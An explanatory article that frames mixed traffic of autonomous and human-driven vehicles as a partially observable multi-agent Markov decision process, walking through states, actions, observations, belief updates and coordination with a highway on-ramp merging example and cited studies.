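# Mixed traffic of autonomous and human-driven vehicles as a partially observable multi-agent Markov decision process

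## What does the model describe, and why does it need many agents with private information?

In mixed traffic, autonomous vehicles (AVs), driven by software, share the road with human drivers. This is already common in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the robotaxi company's own figure of more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. A week earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's driverless rides from freeways, and the company had stopped its freeway rides everywhere. One of the incidents behind the ban involved a Waymo car that tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. A car in that situation has to infer what the drivers around it intend, and its own actions change what they do.

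Researchers in robotics, transportation engineering and machine learning often describe mixed traffic as a partially observable Markov game, a mathematical model with several decision-makers, or agents, each with its own view of the world and its own score. Here the agents are the autonomous vehicles whose software the designer can write. The model treats human drivers as part of the world the agents act in.

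### The control problem

Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, consider N controllable AVs driving along a stretch of road, each from some initial state. Each AV chooses a sequence of driving controls, such as acceleration or steering angle, over a planning period to minimize a cost, which may be shared or individual. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and most of the later literature maximizes reward.) Human drivers and any AVs outside the designer's control make up the background traffic, which moves according to its own dynamics. Di and Shi ask for a control strategy that can run separately on each car and still work when there are many cars.

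Which cars count as controllable depends on who is designing the system. An engineer at one robotaxi company would group a competitor's robotaxi with the human drivers, however good its software is. The controllable cars cannot plan in isolation because their actions depend on one another. Di and Shi note that the cars' rewards may be coupled, that all the cars move within one traffic state, and that one car's position limits what another can do. When they wrote, most research dealt with a single AV among human drivers, or with a platoon of AVs with almost no human traffic around it. They studied the case in between, which they considered more realistic and harder.

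For example, suppose AV 1 leads AV 2 on the main lane of a highway, and human driver H follows AV 2. Human driver R is coming up a ramp and must merge before it ends. The natural place to merge is the gap between AV 1 and AV 2. The designer controls both AVs, so N = 2.

Suppose that R needs this gap to grow by 10 meters within five seconds. AV 2 can do this alone by driving 2 meters per second slower, or AV 1 can by driving 2 meters per second faster. They can also share the adjustment. If both make the full adjustment, the gap grows by 20 meters and H slows down more than necessary. If each leaves the adjustment to the other, R reaches the end of the ramp before the gap is large enough. The AVs also have different information. AV 1 has a clear view of R, but AV 2 blocks its view of H. AV 2 can measure exactly how close H is, but a barrier along the ramp hides R from it for part of the approach.

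*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo et al., 2021) studied a larger version of this scene in simulation, with AVs and human-driven vehicles on both the ramp and the through lane. Each AV could observe only its nearest neighbors within 150 meters along the road, and a limit of five neighbors gave the best performance.

### From one agent to many

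The simplest model that could apply is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent sees everything. Suppose for the moment that the designer controls only AV 2. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything in the past that would help to predict the next state. The state therefore has to include the positions and speeds of all four vehicles and anything else that affects what happens next, including hidden traits such as R's willingness to yield. The behavior of AV 1, H and R is represented in the transition probabilities.

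In an MDP, unlike a one-off choice, actions have consequences over time. By braking gently now, AV 2 may lose a little time but avoid a hard stop three seconds later. The solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state.

No real vehicle can observe the whole state. Di and Shi note that a vehicle may observe the positions and headings of others, and sometimes their speeds, but not their accelerations, and that even complete physical information would not reveal a driver's intentions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) accounts for this by adding to the MDP a set of possible observations and the probability of receiving each one in each situation.

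In a POMDP, a policy maps the history of observations to an action, because the latest observation may leave out something that an earlier one contained. Suppose AV 2 saw a car on the ramp at 20 meters per second two seconds ago, but the barrier now hides it and the ramp looks empty. A policy that used only the current observation might close the gap just as R arrived. Storing the whole history is clumsy, so an agent can instead keep a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and update it by Bayes' rule after each new observation. With a single agent, this loses nothing because the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) explains.

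Now let the designer control AV 1 too. It is tempting to keep using the single-agent model, and there are two ways to try.

One option is to give each AV its own POMDP and treat the other AV as part of the environment, like H and R. This works as long as the other AV's policy stays fixed, but fails when both AVs are learning. For example, AV 2 may learn that AV 1 never makes room for merging cars and adapt to that. If AV 1 meanwhile learns to make room, AV 2's adaptation becomes wrong. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists among the features of multi-agent learning that each agent's learning changes the environment for all the others. Di and Shi add that the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply, because they assume a Markovian environment whose rules do not change.

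The other way is to treat both AVs as one agent. A central controller would receive everything that both cars observe and send each its action, which makes the problem an ordinary POMDP again. But this needs fast and reliable communication between the cars, and the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the number of AVs. Chen and colleagues gave each AV five high-level actions, so two AVs have 25 combinations and ten have almost ten million. Di and Shi expect different companies to build AVs to different specifications, which would make it hard for the cars to cooperate on a common goal. They therefore treat each AV as an independent agent with its own goal, such as getting its passenger to a destination by the shortest path.

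In this model, the AVs choose separately, using separate information, but the outcome depends on all of their choices. In the ramp scene, AV 2 has to predict whether AV 1 is about to speed up. That depends on what AV 1 has seen of R, which AV 2 has not seen. AV 2 is therefore uncertain about both the road and AV 1's observations, and AV 1 is in the same position with regard to AV 2. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues point out that agents in this situation generally have no common estimate of the state, so the belief that makes a single-agent POMDP manageable does not carry over directly. Going from one agent to two also puts the problem in a provably harder computational class, even when the two share the same objective.

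A designer can still work out all the policies together in advance, with full knowledge of the simulated road. But when the cars drive, each one can use only its own observations.

### The full model

Di and Shi write the partially observable Markov game as a tuple, which is simply an ordered list of its parts. With their separate list of observation functions included, the parts are these:

- **N**, the number of controlled AVs, with i = 1, …, N as the label of each.
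- **S**, the set of states. A state s describes all the vehicles on the road, including human-driven ones and AVs that the designer does not control.
- **A_i**, the set of actions open to AV i. One action from each AV makes up the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_N).
- **O_i**, the set of observations that AV i can receive.
- **G_i(o_i | s)**, the observation function: the probability that AV i receives private observation o_i in state s.
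- **P(s′ | s, a)**, the transition function: the probability of next state s′, given the present state and the joint action.
- **r_i(s, a, s′)**, the reward: the number that scores the time step for AV i.
- **γ**, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

To run the model one also needs a starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states.

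H and R have no action sets, observations or rewards in this list. They appear in the state s as vehicles with positions and speeds, and their decisions are one reason the transition function P is probabilistic. The model treats them as part of the environment because the designer cannot choose their policies. This does not imply that human drivers lack goals or perception.

In Di and Shi's version of the tuple, each AV has a separate observation function that depends only on the state. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman use one table for the observations of all agents together, and it also depends on the action just taken. Their form is more general because it can represent a patch of fog that degrades every car's sensors at once. Separate functions can represent this only if the state includes the fog. A fixed N is also a simplification, since cars enter and leave any real stretch of highway.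 In *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the set of controlled AVs change from one time step to the next, so the size of the joint action changes too.

Here is one time step in the ramp scene, half a second long, say.

1. **Observe.** AV 1 receives o_1, which has R on the ramp, slightly behind and gaining, and AV 2 farther back. H is missing from it. AV 2 receives o_2, which has AV 1 ahead, H close behind, and an empty ramp, because R is behind the barrier.
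2. **Act together.** AV 1's policy turns its observations into a slight acceleration. AV 2's policy turns its own into holding speed. Neither car learns the other's choice before making its own. The joint action is a = (accelerate, hold).
3. **Transition.** P assigns probabilities to what can happen next. Most likely R notices the gap opening and speeds up to take it, but R may also hesitate. H may drift closer to AV 2 or drop back. One of these next states occurs.
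4. **Reward.** AV 1 receives r_1 and AV 2 receives r_2. AV 1 might lose a little for the extra acceleration, and AV 2 might gain a little for a smooth half second.
5. **Observe again.** R clears the barrier and turns up in AV 2's new observation. AV 2 can now help to widen the gap, half a second later than it could have if it had known what AV 1 knew.

The cycle repeats until the cars reach the end of the road section or another stopping point, such as a collision. The designer uses the rewards to compute or train the policies, but a finished policy needs only the observations when it runs on the road.

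A policy π_i for AV i gives the probability of each action, given what AV i has observed. Di and Shi write it as a function of the current observation, which keeps it compact. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman let it depend on the whole local history. The difference would matter in cases like the car behind the barrier.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole drive. The usual choice is the expected discounted return:

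$$J_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The reward at the first step counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The expectation averages over the random starting state, observations and transitions, and over any randomness in the policies. For a maneuver with a fixed end, some authors drop γ and sum the rewards over a set number of steps.

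The discount factor γ can change which action is better for an AV, even in identical traffic. Suppose AV 2 would receive rewards of 0.2, 1, 1 and 1 over four steps if it made room for R at once, and 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 1 if it held its speed and had to deal with R later. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about 2.64 for making room and 2.41 for holding speed. With γ = 0.5, they are about 1.08 and 1.43, so holding speed is better.

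AV i's expected return, J_i, depends on all N policies, but AV i can choose only its own. Di and Shi therefore define the policy each AV seeks as a best response, meaning one that maximizes its expected return while the other AVs' policies stay fixed.

### The names in use

The model goes by several names, which authors do not always use strictly. "Markov game" and "stochastic game" mean the same thing, so a partially observable Markov game is the same as a partially observable stochastic game. *TSC* (2026), on AVs in interactive driving, uses "partially observable stochastic game", and *Hybrid Differential Reward* (2025), on cooperative driving among human-driven vehicles, uses a variant of "partially observable Markov game".

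The other common name is decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2004), Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues give each agent in the general game its own reward function, and reserve the name Dec-POMDP for games in which all agents have the same reward function. With only one agent, their model reduces to a POMDP.

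| Model | Agents | What each agent observes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One | The whole state | One |
| POMDP | One | Part of the state | One |
| Markov game | Several | The whole state | One for each agent |
| Partially observable Markov game | Several | A private observation | One for each agent |
| Dec-POMDP | Several | A private observation | One for all agents |

"Decentralized" means that each agent makes its own decisions using the information available to it. Agents in a Dec-POMDP have a common goal, but they don't have access to one another's sensor data. AVs with separate rewards can still have interests in common. AV 1 and AV 2 are both worse off if R hits one of them and traffic stops, even if each would rather the other made room.

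Recent work on mixed traffic often uses the shared-reward form. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026), for example, uses a single team reward based on traffic flow over the whole road, minus a penalty for harsh acceleration and braking. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a Dec-POMDP to AVs at intersections without traffic signals, and *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2026) applies one to AVs that observe other vehicles only within a fixed range.

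In other papers, the model's name is a poor guide to its type. Chen and colleagues call their merging problem a POMDP, although it has many agents. Each AV's reward is an average over itself and its neighbors, so two AVs with different neighbors can receive different rewards in the same time step. By the 2004 definition, this makes the model a partially observable Markov game, even though its aim is cooperative. *Hybrid Differential Reward* includes "game" in its model's name, but the model's tuple has only one reward function. If that function gives every vehicle the same reward, the model is a Dec-POMDP. *Z-Merge* (2025), also on ramp merging, uses a "multi-agent POMDP" in which a roadside unit sends the AVs information about whole zones of the road, so part of what each AV observes is not private.

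The reward functions are a safer guide than the name, because they determine what a solution can be. With one shared reward, the goal can be the joint policy that earns the team the most. With separate rewards, there may be no set of policies that is best for every AV, and each policy has to be judged against what the others do. The ramp scene can be either kind of problem, even with the same road and sensors. It is a Dec-POMDP if AV 1 and AV 2 belong to one fleet whose operator cares only about the total delay. It is a partially observable Markov game with separate rewards if each AV counts only its own passenger's delay.

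## What goes into the state, and what can each vehicle do?

Di and Shi describe the physical state of a car with five numbers: its position along the road, its position across the road, its heading, its speed and its acceleration. The full state lists these for every vehicle, whoever is driving. In the ramp scene, it therefore holds 20 physical numbers. At one moment, it might look like this:

| Vehicle | Lane | Distance to end of ramp | Speed | Acceleration | Hidden traits |
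|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV 1 | Main | 115 m | 24 m/s | 0 | None |
| R | Ramp | 125 m | 25 m/s | 0 | Rarely yields; intends to merge ahead of AV 2 |
| AV 2 | Main | 145 m | 24 m/s | 0 | None |
| H | Main | 170 m | 25 m/s | 0 | Likes to stay about one second behind the next car |

Here the state uses each car's lane as its position across the road, and all four cars head straight along their lanes. Distances are measured from each car's front bumper. No sensor measures the hidden traits.

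The state has to include road features that change, such as a traffic light or a lane closure. The designer can build fixed features, such as where the ramp ends, into the transition function instead. The layout itself becomes a state variable if one policy has to work on many roads.

Other researchers adjust the list to suit the problem. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, study an intersection without traffic lights. For each vehicle, they record position, speed, acceleration, lane, distance to the stop line, waiting time, whether it will turn left or go straight, and whether it is an AV. They include waiting time partly because their reward depends on it.

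Whether the state needs to include acceleration depends on how quickly the simulated cars respond to commands. In *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, an AV's chosen acceleration takes effect at once, so its position and speed are enough to predict where it goes next. If the brakes took time to build up pressure, the current acceleration would help predict the next speed. The same paper divides the road into cells and records the density and average speed of traffic in each, plus the position and speed of every AV, but it doesn't track individual human drivers. This suits its reward, which mostly measures traffic flow, but it would not suit the ramp scene, where a great deal depends on whether R is beside the gap or 20 meters behind it.

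### Leaving out the human drivers

*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) defines the set of states as "all configurations that N AVs can take". Read literally, this leaves out the human-driven vehicles, which make up most of the traffic in the simulation (18 vehicles, against 4 AVs). The wording is probably loose, since the AVs' observations and rewards both depend on human-driven vehicles and could not be computed from a state that held only AVs.

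A literal reading fails in the ramp scene. Suppose AV 1 and AV 2 are exactly where the table puts them, and both hold their speed. R may be coming up the ramp to squeeze in between them, or the ramp may be empty. If the state includes only the AVs, both situations have the same state and joint action, so the transition function must give them the same probabilities for what happens next. Those probabilities can at best average the two cases, so AV 2 plans for a mixture of R merging and an empty ramp. Earlier states would also help tell the situations apart, so the state no longer has the Markov property.

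### Keeping the Markov property

As a formula, the property is:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0, a_0)$$

The right side adds the whole past, which makes no difference if the property holds.

Human drivers can be unpredictable without violating the Markov property. The property fails when their behavior has a pattern over time and the state omits its cause. Suppose half of all drivers on the ramp are cooperative and half are assertive. In each half second, a cooperative driver eases off with probability 0.8 and an assertive one with probability 0.2. A driver who has just appeared eases off with probability 0.5. For one who has gone three half seconds without easing off, the probability is only about 0.21, because that driver is almost certainly assertive. Past behavior therefore helps predict the driver's next action until the driver type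 θ_R is added to the state. The probability is then 0.8 or 0.2, regardless of what happened earlier.

Driver types can differ widely in the gap they want. Valiente and colleagues simulate aggressive drivers who want 1 meter plus the distance covered in half a second, and conservative drivers who want 6 meters plus the distance covered in three seconds. At H's speed of 25 meters per second, these gaps are 13.5 and 81 meters. If the cars are 5 meters long, H is 20 meters behind AV 2. At that distance and speed, an aggressive H would have room to close up, while a conservative H would brake.

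The state has to include intentions for the same reason, but they change faster than driver types. R may plan to merge ahead of AV 2 and then decide not to, so the transition function also has to describe how intentions change.

An AV can only guess at these hidden entries. Its guess is not part of the true state, and treating it as fact can be dangerous. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* gives the example of an AV that relies on a prediction that a human driver will stay in lane, and crashes when the driver changes lanes. The paper derives an upper limit on the resulting error in the AV's estimate of future reward, and this limit rises in proportion to the prediction's uncertainty.

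Because drivers take time to react, current positions and speeds may not be enough to predict what they do next. Suppose H takes one second, or two time steps, to respond to the car in front. AV 2 is now driving at 24 meters per second. It may have held that speed for a while, or it may have just braked from 26 and released the pedal. Current positions and speeds could be the same in both cases, but in the second case H is about to brake. Including AV 2's last two actions in the state distinguishes the two cases.

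Engineers use this remedy, called state augmentation, to handle delays in the data a controlled vehicle receives. *Multi-Timescale Control and Communications with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a late reading of a vehicle's driving status is not Markov by itself, but becomes Markov when combined with a record of the vehicle's actions. The proof treats the up-to-date status as Markov by ignoring the actions of the vehicles ahead, which would matter a lot on a busy ramp. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency* (2024) applies the idea to merging. Its controller receives the late observation, the length of the delay, which varies, and a list of recent actions, which shows what the car has done since the observation.

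According to *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), most earlier work on delay used augmentation, which adds a record of recent actions to the state. One example is a study of AV braking with delays of up to three steps. The drawback of augmentation is that it enlarges the state space. An AV with five possible actions has 125 possible records over three steps, so each physical state becomes 125 augmented states.

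### Vehicles that enter and leave

A new human-driven vehicle only makes the state longer, but a new AV also adds an agent, and the standard model has a fixed number of agents.

One workaround is to keep the number of controlled vehicles fixed and fill the empty places. *Stochastic Graph Neural Network-based Value Decomposition for MARL in Internet of Vehicles* (2023) sets the number at 13 for a simulated highway merge. When fewer are present, it pads the state with zeros, and when there are more, it treats the extra ones as human-driven. *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023), in which the controller works from images, does the same at a merge with five vehicles and fills the empty places with black images. This changes the problem, because a sixth AV in the five-vehicle case has no entry in the joint action, so its driving becomes part of the transition function, like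 H's and R's.

Padding can also be ambiguous. If positions are relative to the observing car, a row of zeros could mean either padding or another car in exactly the same place. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) adds a marker to each row of an AV's observation to show whether the row describes a real vehicle.

The set of agents can instead change over time, as in the work of Han and colleagues. In *COIN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study AV-only traffic. They list the agents active at each time step and count a car's own rewards only between its entry and exit. *TANDEM* (2026) builds on the open Dec-POMDP, a model in which agents enter and leave as part of the dynamics. Fan and colleagues let an AV make crossing decisions only when it is first in its lane and near the intersection. Until then, it follows the car ahead.

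The number of AVs is easier to vary when each AV runs its own policy. In a merge simulation from *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021), a centralized policy could control at most five AVs, while a distributed policy had no limit.

### What one AV can do

Di and Shi give each AV two continuous controls, acceleration and steering angle. These allow any movement the car can physically make, including a swerve around debris, but the AV then has a lot to learn, including basics such as staying in its lane. Zhang and colleagues prefer continuous steering and throttle because a short list of high-level choices omits the fine control that driving requires, though they acknowledge that this makes a stable policy harder to learn.

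A simpler option is to let each AV control only its acceleration. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* lets each AV choose any value between a minimum and a maximum. An AV can still open a gap by changing speed, but if the main road had a second lane, AV 2 could not move into it to make room for R.

Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, limit the choice of acceleration to three values: speed up at 1.5 meters per second squared, hold speed, or brake at 3.5. Each time step lasts half a second, so one step of braking lowers speed by 1.75 meters per second. To slow by exactly 2 meters per second, AV 2 would need two steps of braking and two of acceleration. With continuous control, it could brake at 1 meter per second squared for two seconds.

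In many studies of highway driving, a vehicle can change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, speed up, slow down, or carry on as before. The policy picks one of these five maneuvers, and a lower-level controller carries it out. Toghi and colleagues compute the steering and acceleration with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which repeatedly measures how far the car is from its target and corrects the error. They then compute the car's motion from a simplified vehicle model with one front and one rear wheel.

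With five maneuvers, the AV compares only five options and does not need to learn how to hold a lane. But it cannot brake and change lanes in the same step, or choose how hard to brake. The lower-level controller also becomes part of the transition function, so "slow down" may lead to a different next state on a car with a different controller. A policy trained with one controller may not work as well with another.

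Fan and colleagues need only two actions, stop and go, because their AVs just have to decide when to enter the intersection. These actions would be too crude for the ramp scene, where the AVs have to adjust a gap while moving.

All of these action sets include choices that are dangerous in some situations. Valiente and colleagues add a safety check before the car carries out the action its policy chose. The check looks several steps ahead and computes the time to collision, which is how long until two vehicles would hit each other. If that time is below a threshold, the check blocks the action and the AV takes the safe action its policy rates highest. Always taking the safest action instead could make the AVs so cautious that they hold up traffic. If every action is unsafe, the car takes the one with the best safety score. During training, the AV also receives a penalty for the blocked action,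 so it can learn from the mistake without crashing.

Such a check is only as reliable as its prediction of what the other cars will do. AVs in this system do not share their chosen actions, so AV 1 could judge it safe to slow down while AV 2 judges it safe to speed up, even though the two actions together are unsafe.

### Choosing together

The number of joint actions is the number of actions per AV, raised to the power of the number of AVs:

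| Controlled AVs | Stop or go | Three accelerations | Five maneuvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 625 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | About 206 trillion | About 9 × 10²⁰ |

Yan and Wu's busiest simulated settings had around 30 vehicles on the road at a time, and in some runs all of them were AVs. With that many AVs, a policy that assigned a separate probability to every joint action would be far too large to learn.

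Their solution, which is common in this field, is to build the joint policy out of one policy per vehicle:

$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_N \mid o_1, \dots, o_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$$

The probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities of the individual AVs' actions. For one set of observations, four AVs with five maneuvers each need 20 probabilities instead of 625, and ten need 50 instead of about 9.8 million. Yan and Wu also use the same neural network for every AV, so the policy does not grow with the number of AVs.

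Some kinds of coordination are impossible when the AVs decide independently. Suppose R needs exactly one of the two AVs to adjust its speed, and the fleet operator wants them to share the inconvenience equally. The ideal joint policy has AV 1 speed up half the time and AV 2 slow down the other half, but never both. If each AV instead decides independently to adjust with probability one half, both adjust a quarter of the time and neither adjusts another quarter of the time. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues make the same point in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* with a menu that should be either vodka with pickles or milk with cereal. If separate controllers choose the drink and the food at random, they will sometimes produce a mismatch such as vodka with cereal.

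This matters less if every AV can see the whole state and all share one reward. Peshkin and colleagues point out that there is then a best joint policy in which each agent acts without randomness. For example, AV 2 could always be the one to adjust. That would treat the cars unequally but wouldn't reduce the fleet's reward.

A shared network can make the problem worse. Two AVs that run the same network and receive identical observations adjust with the same probability p, so the chance that exactly one adjusts is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. In the ramp scene, the AVs can tell which one is in front, so they can still take different roles. Two AVs that reach an intersection from opposite sides at the same moment may have no such cue to distinguish them.

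A shared random signal would break the tie. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves that agents can reproduce this kind of either-or choice exactly if they all receive the same random bit. AV 1 could adjust when the bit is 0 and AV 2 when it is 1, without exchanging messages. The agents could also choose in turn, each knowing the earlier choices. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this can represent any joint policy when the agents see the full state, but describes it as a small step toward central control. On the road, AV 2 would have to wait for AV 1's decision in every time step.

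Private information is a harder obstacle. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) argues that independent policies cannot enforce rules about the joint action, such as a rule that exactly K agents must act. They can if the designer names the K agents in advance, but not if the right choice depends on something that only some of the agents know. Suppose AV 2 should normally slow down, but AV 1 should speed up instead when H is tailgating AV 2, which happens 30 percent of the time. Only AV 2 can see H. AV 1 has to act without knowing whether H is tailgating, so under independent policies the right car alone adjusts at most 70 percent of the time.

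A random bit does not help here because it carries no information about H, so AV 2 needs to send a message. In Fan and colleagues' work, each AV broadcasts whether it intends to stop or go. It then compares its own intention with those it has received, and changes "go" to "stop" if there is a conflict. The transition function uses the resulting action, which may differ from the one the policy chose. Messages can arrive late or get lost, so two AVs may still resolve the same conflict using different information.

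## What does each vehicle know, and how does it handle what it cannot see?

What an AV receives of the state depends on its observation function, G_i(o_i | s). Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, writes such a function for a single AV in simulated highway traffic:

$$o_t = M_t \odot s_t + \epsilon_t$$

Here s_t is the state as a list of numbers. The mask M_t is a list of ones and zeros of the same length, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in the mask blanks out an entry the AV cannot see. The term ε_t adds random sensor error. With several AVs, each needs its own mask and error term. In the ramp scene, AV 2's mask blanks out R while the barrier blocks its view, and AV 1's mask blanks out H.

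Observations are incomplete because vehicles can be out of range or hidden behind something, sensors make errors, and no sensor measures a driver's traits.

Range is the easiest sensing limit to specify. In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, an AV receives the relative position, speed, acceleration and lane of every vehicle within a fixed range. In *HyPlan* (2025), the AV receives only the positions of road users in its unobstructed view, so it has to infer their speeds and headings from successive positions.

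A blocked view is dangerous partly because it can look like an empty road. Haklidir found that a common way of measuring an AV's uncertainty misses this problem. The method trains several small neural networks to predict the next observation and treats differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. The predictions soon became very similar, even though each vehicle was hidden half the time. A hidden vehicle was a row of zeros in both the input and the correct answer, so the networks learned to predict the visible traffic, and nothing in training made their predictions about hidden vehicles differ.

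Sensor error is often less of a problem, because repeated readings reduce it. If each reading of R's speed is off by about 1 meter per second, and the errors are independent, the average of four readings is off by about half that. But four readings take two seconds in the ramp scene, and R may change speed in that time.

Driver traits would stay hidden even with perfect sensors. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) isolates this problem by giving the AV the exact position and speed of every nearby car. Each driver's preferred speed, preferred time gap and politeness are included in the state but not in the observation.

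### An observation as a table

Toghi and colleagues represent each AV's observation as a matrix with one row per vehicle. The first row describes the AV itself, the second describes the car trying to merge, and the rest describe the nearest other vehicles. Each row contains a marker for whether the vehicle is real, its position and velocity along and across the road, its heading (as a cosine and a sine), a flag for whether it is an AV, and its last h maneuvers.

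In the ramp scene, a simplified version for AV 2 might look like this, with h = 2:

| Vehicle | Present | Position along road | Speed | AV flag | Last two maneuvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV 2 itself | 1 | 145 m before end of ramp | 24 m/s | 1 | Hold, hold |
| Merging car (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| AV 1 | 1 | 30 m ahead | Same as AV 2 | 1 | Hold, hold |
| H | 1 | 25 m behind | 1 m/s faster | 0 | Speed up, speed up |

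R's row is blank because of the barrier. H's history shows that H has been closing in, which hints at H's preferred gap in a way a single snapshot could not. A human driver does not broadcast a list of maneuvers, so on a real road the AV would have to infer this column from H's motion.

To check whether parts of the matrix were useful, Toghi and colleagues trained AVs with and without them:

| What the AVs observed | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash |
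|---|---|---|
| Without the AV flag | 5.0% | 10.4% |
| With the AV flag | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Without the merging car's row | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| With the merging car's row | 1.7% | 8.3% |

The row for the merging car made more difference than the flag. Without that row, the merging car can drop out of the matrix when other vehicles are closer, and its row can change from one moment to the next. If these percentages come from the 2,000 test episodes that Toghi and colleagues describe, the merging car's row prevented about 50 failed merges, which is well beyond what chance could produce, and the flag prevented about 24, which is near the edge of what chance could produce. Neither comparison shows how much the results would vary if the AVs were retrained from scratch.

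Toghi and colleagues also varied the length of the history and plotted the effect. They list h = 10 in their settings. A longer history makes the matrix bigger, and how much bigger depends on the encoding. Ten past maneuvers add 50 numbers to a row that otherwise has eight if each maneuver is encoded with a separate bit for each of the five possible maneuvers, but only ten if each is encoded as a single whole number.

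### Inferring a driver's type

A history helps only if the AV can draw the right conclusion from it. The standard method is to keep a belief about each driver's type and update it by Bayes' rule whenever the driver does something:

$$b'(\theta_k) = \frac{P(u_k \mid \theta_k, q)\; b(\theta_k)}{\sum_{\theta} P(u_k \mid \theta, q)\; b(\theta)}$$

Here b is the old belief about driver k, b′ is the new one, q is the observed positions and speeds, and u_k is what the driver just did. The numerator multiplies the old belief in a type by the probability that a driver of that type would have done this. The denominator makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

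Suppose R has cleared the barrier, and AV 2 assigns a probability of 0.6 to R being cautious and 0.4 to R being aggressive. AV 2 is almost level with R, and R speeds up. In this position, a cautious driver would speed up 10 percent of the time and an aggressive one 70 percent.

| Type of driver | Old belief | Probability of speeding up | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
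| Aggressive | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

The products add up to 0.34, and dividing each by this total gives the new belief. One action has doubled the probability that R is aggressive. If R now eases off, which a cautious driver would do 70 percent of the time and an aggressive one 20 percent, the probability falls to 0.57.

This version assumes that the driver's type does not change. Intentions do change, and so do positions, so the general update also has to predict. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, write it as:

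$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o' \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\eta}$$

The sum is the prediction step, which uses the transition function to carry the old belief forward one time step. The first factor then weights each possible new state s′ by how well it fits the new observation o′, and η makes the probabilities add up to 1. AV 2 could use the prediction step to keep track of a car that disappears behind the barrier. It would estimate that the car is continuing along the ramp at roughly its last known speed, with growing uncertainty.

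Real drivers differ in more ways than two labels can capture. Sunberg and Kochenderfer use eight traits, such as a preferred time gap that ranges from one second for the most aggressive drivers to two for the most timid. An exact update over all combinations would take too long, so they use a particle filter, which represents the belief about each driver as up to 5,000 guesses at their traits. At each step, the filter simulates what the driver would do under each guess and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the driver's actual speed and lane well. It then draws the next set of guesses according to these weights, so poor guesses gradually disappear.

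### What planning with a belief gains

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested the value of such beliefs in a difficult maneuver. A single simulated AV had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometer. The simulation ruled out crashes, so they counted an episode as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or became unusually slow.

They compared several planners that used the same basic search method but treated drivers' traits differently. One assumed that every driver was average. It reached the left lane often but caused many unsafe situations. Another treated each driver's traits as if they were redrawn at every moment, which left nothing to learn. It could be very safe, but its success rate in reaching the left lane never exceeded 80 percent. The best planner kept a belief about each driver's traits and accounted for how that belief would change during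 the maneuver. Compared with the planners that learned nothing, it typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half.

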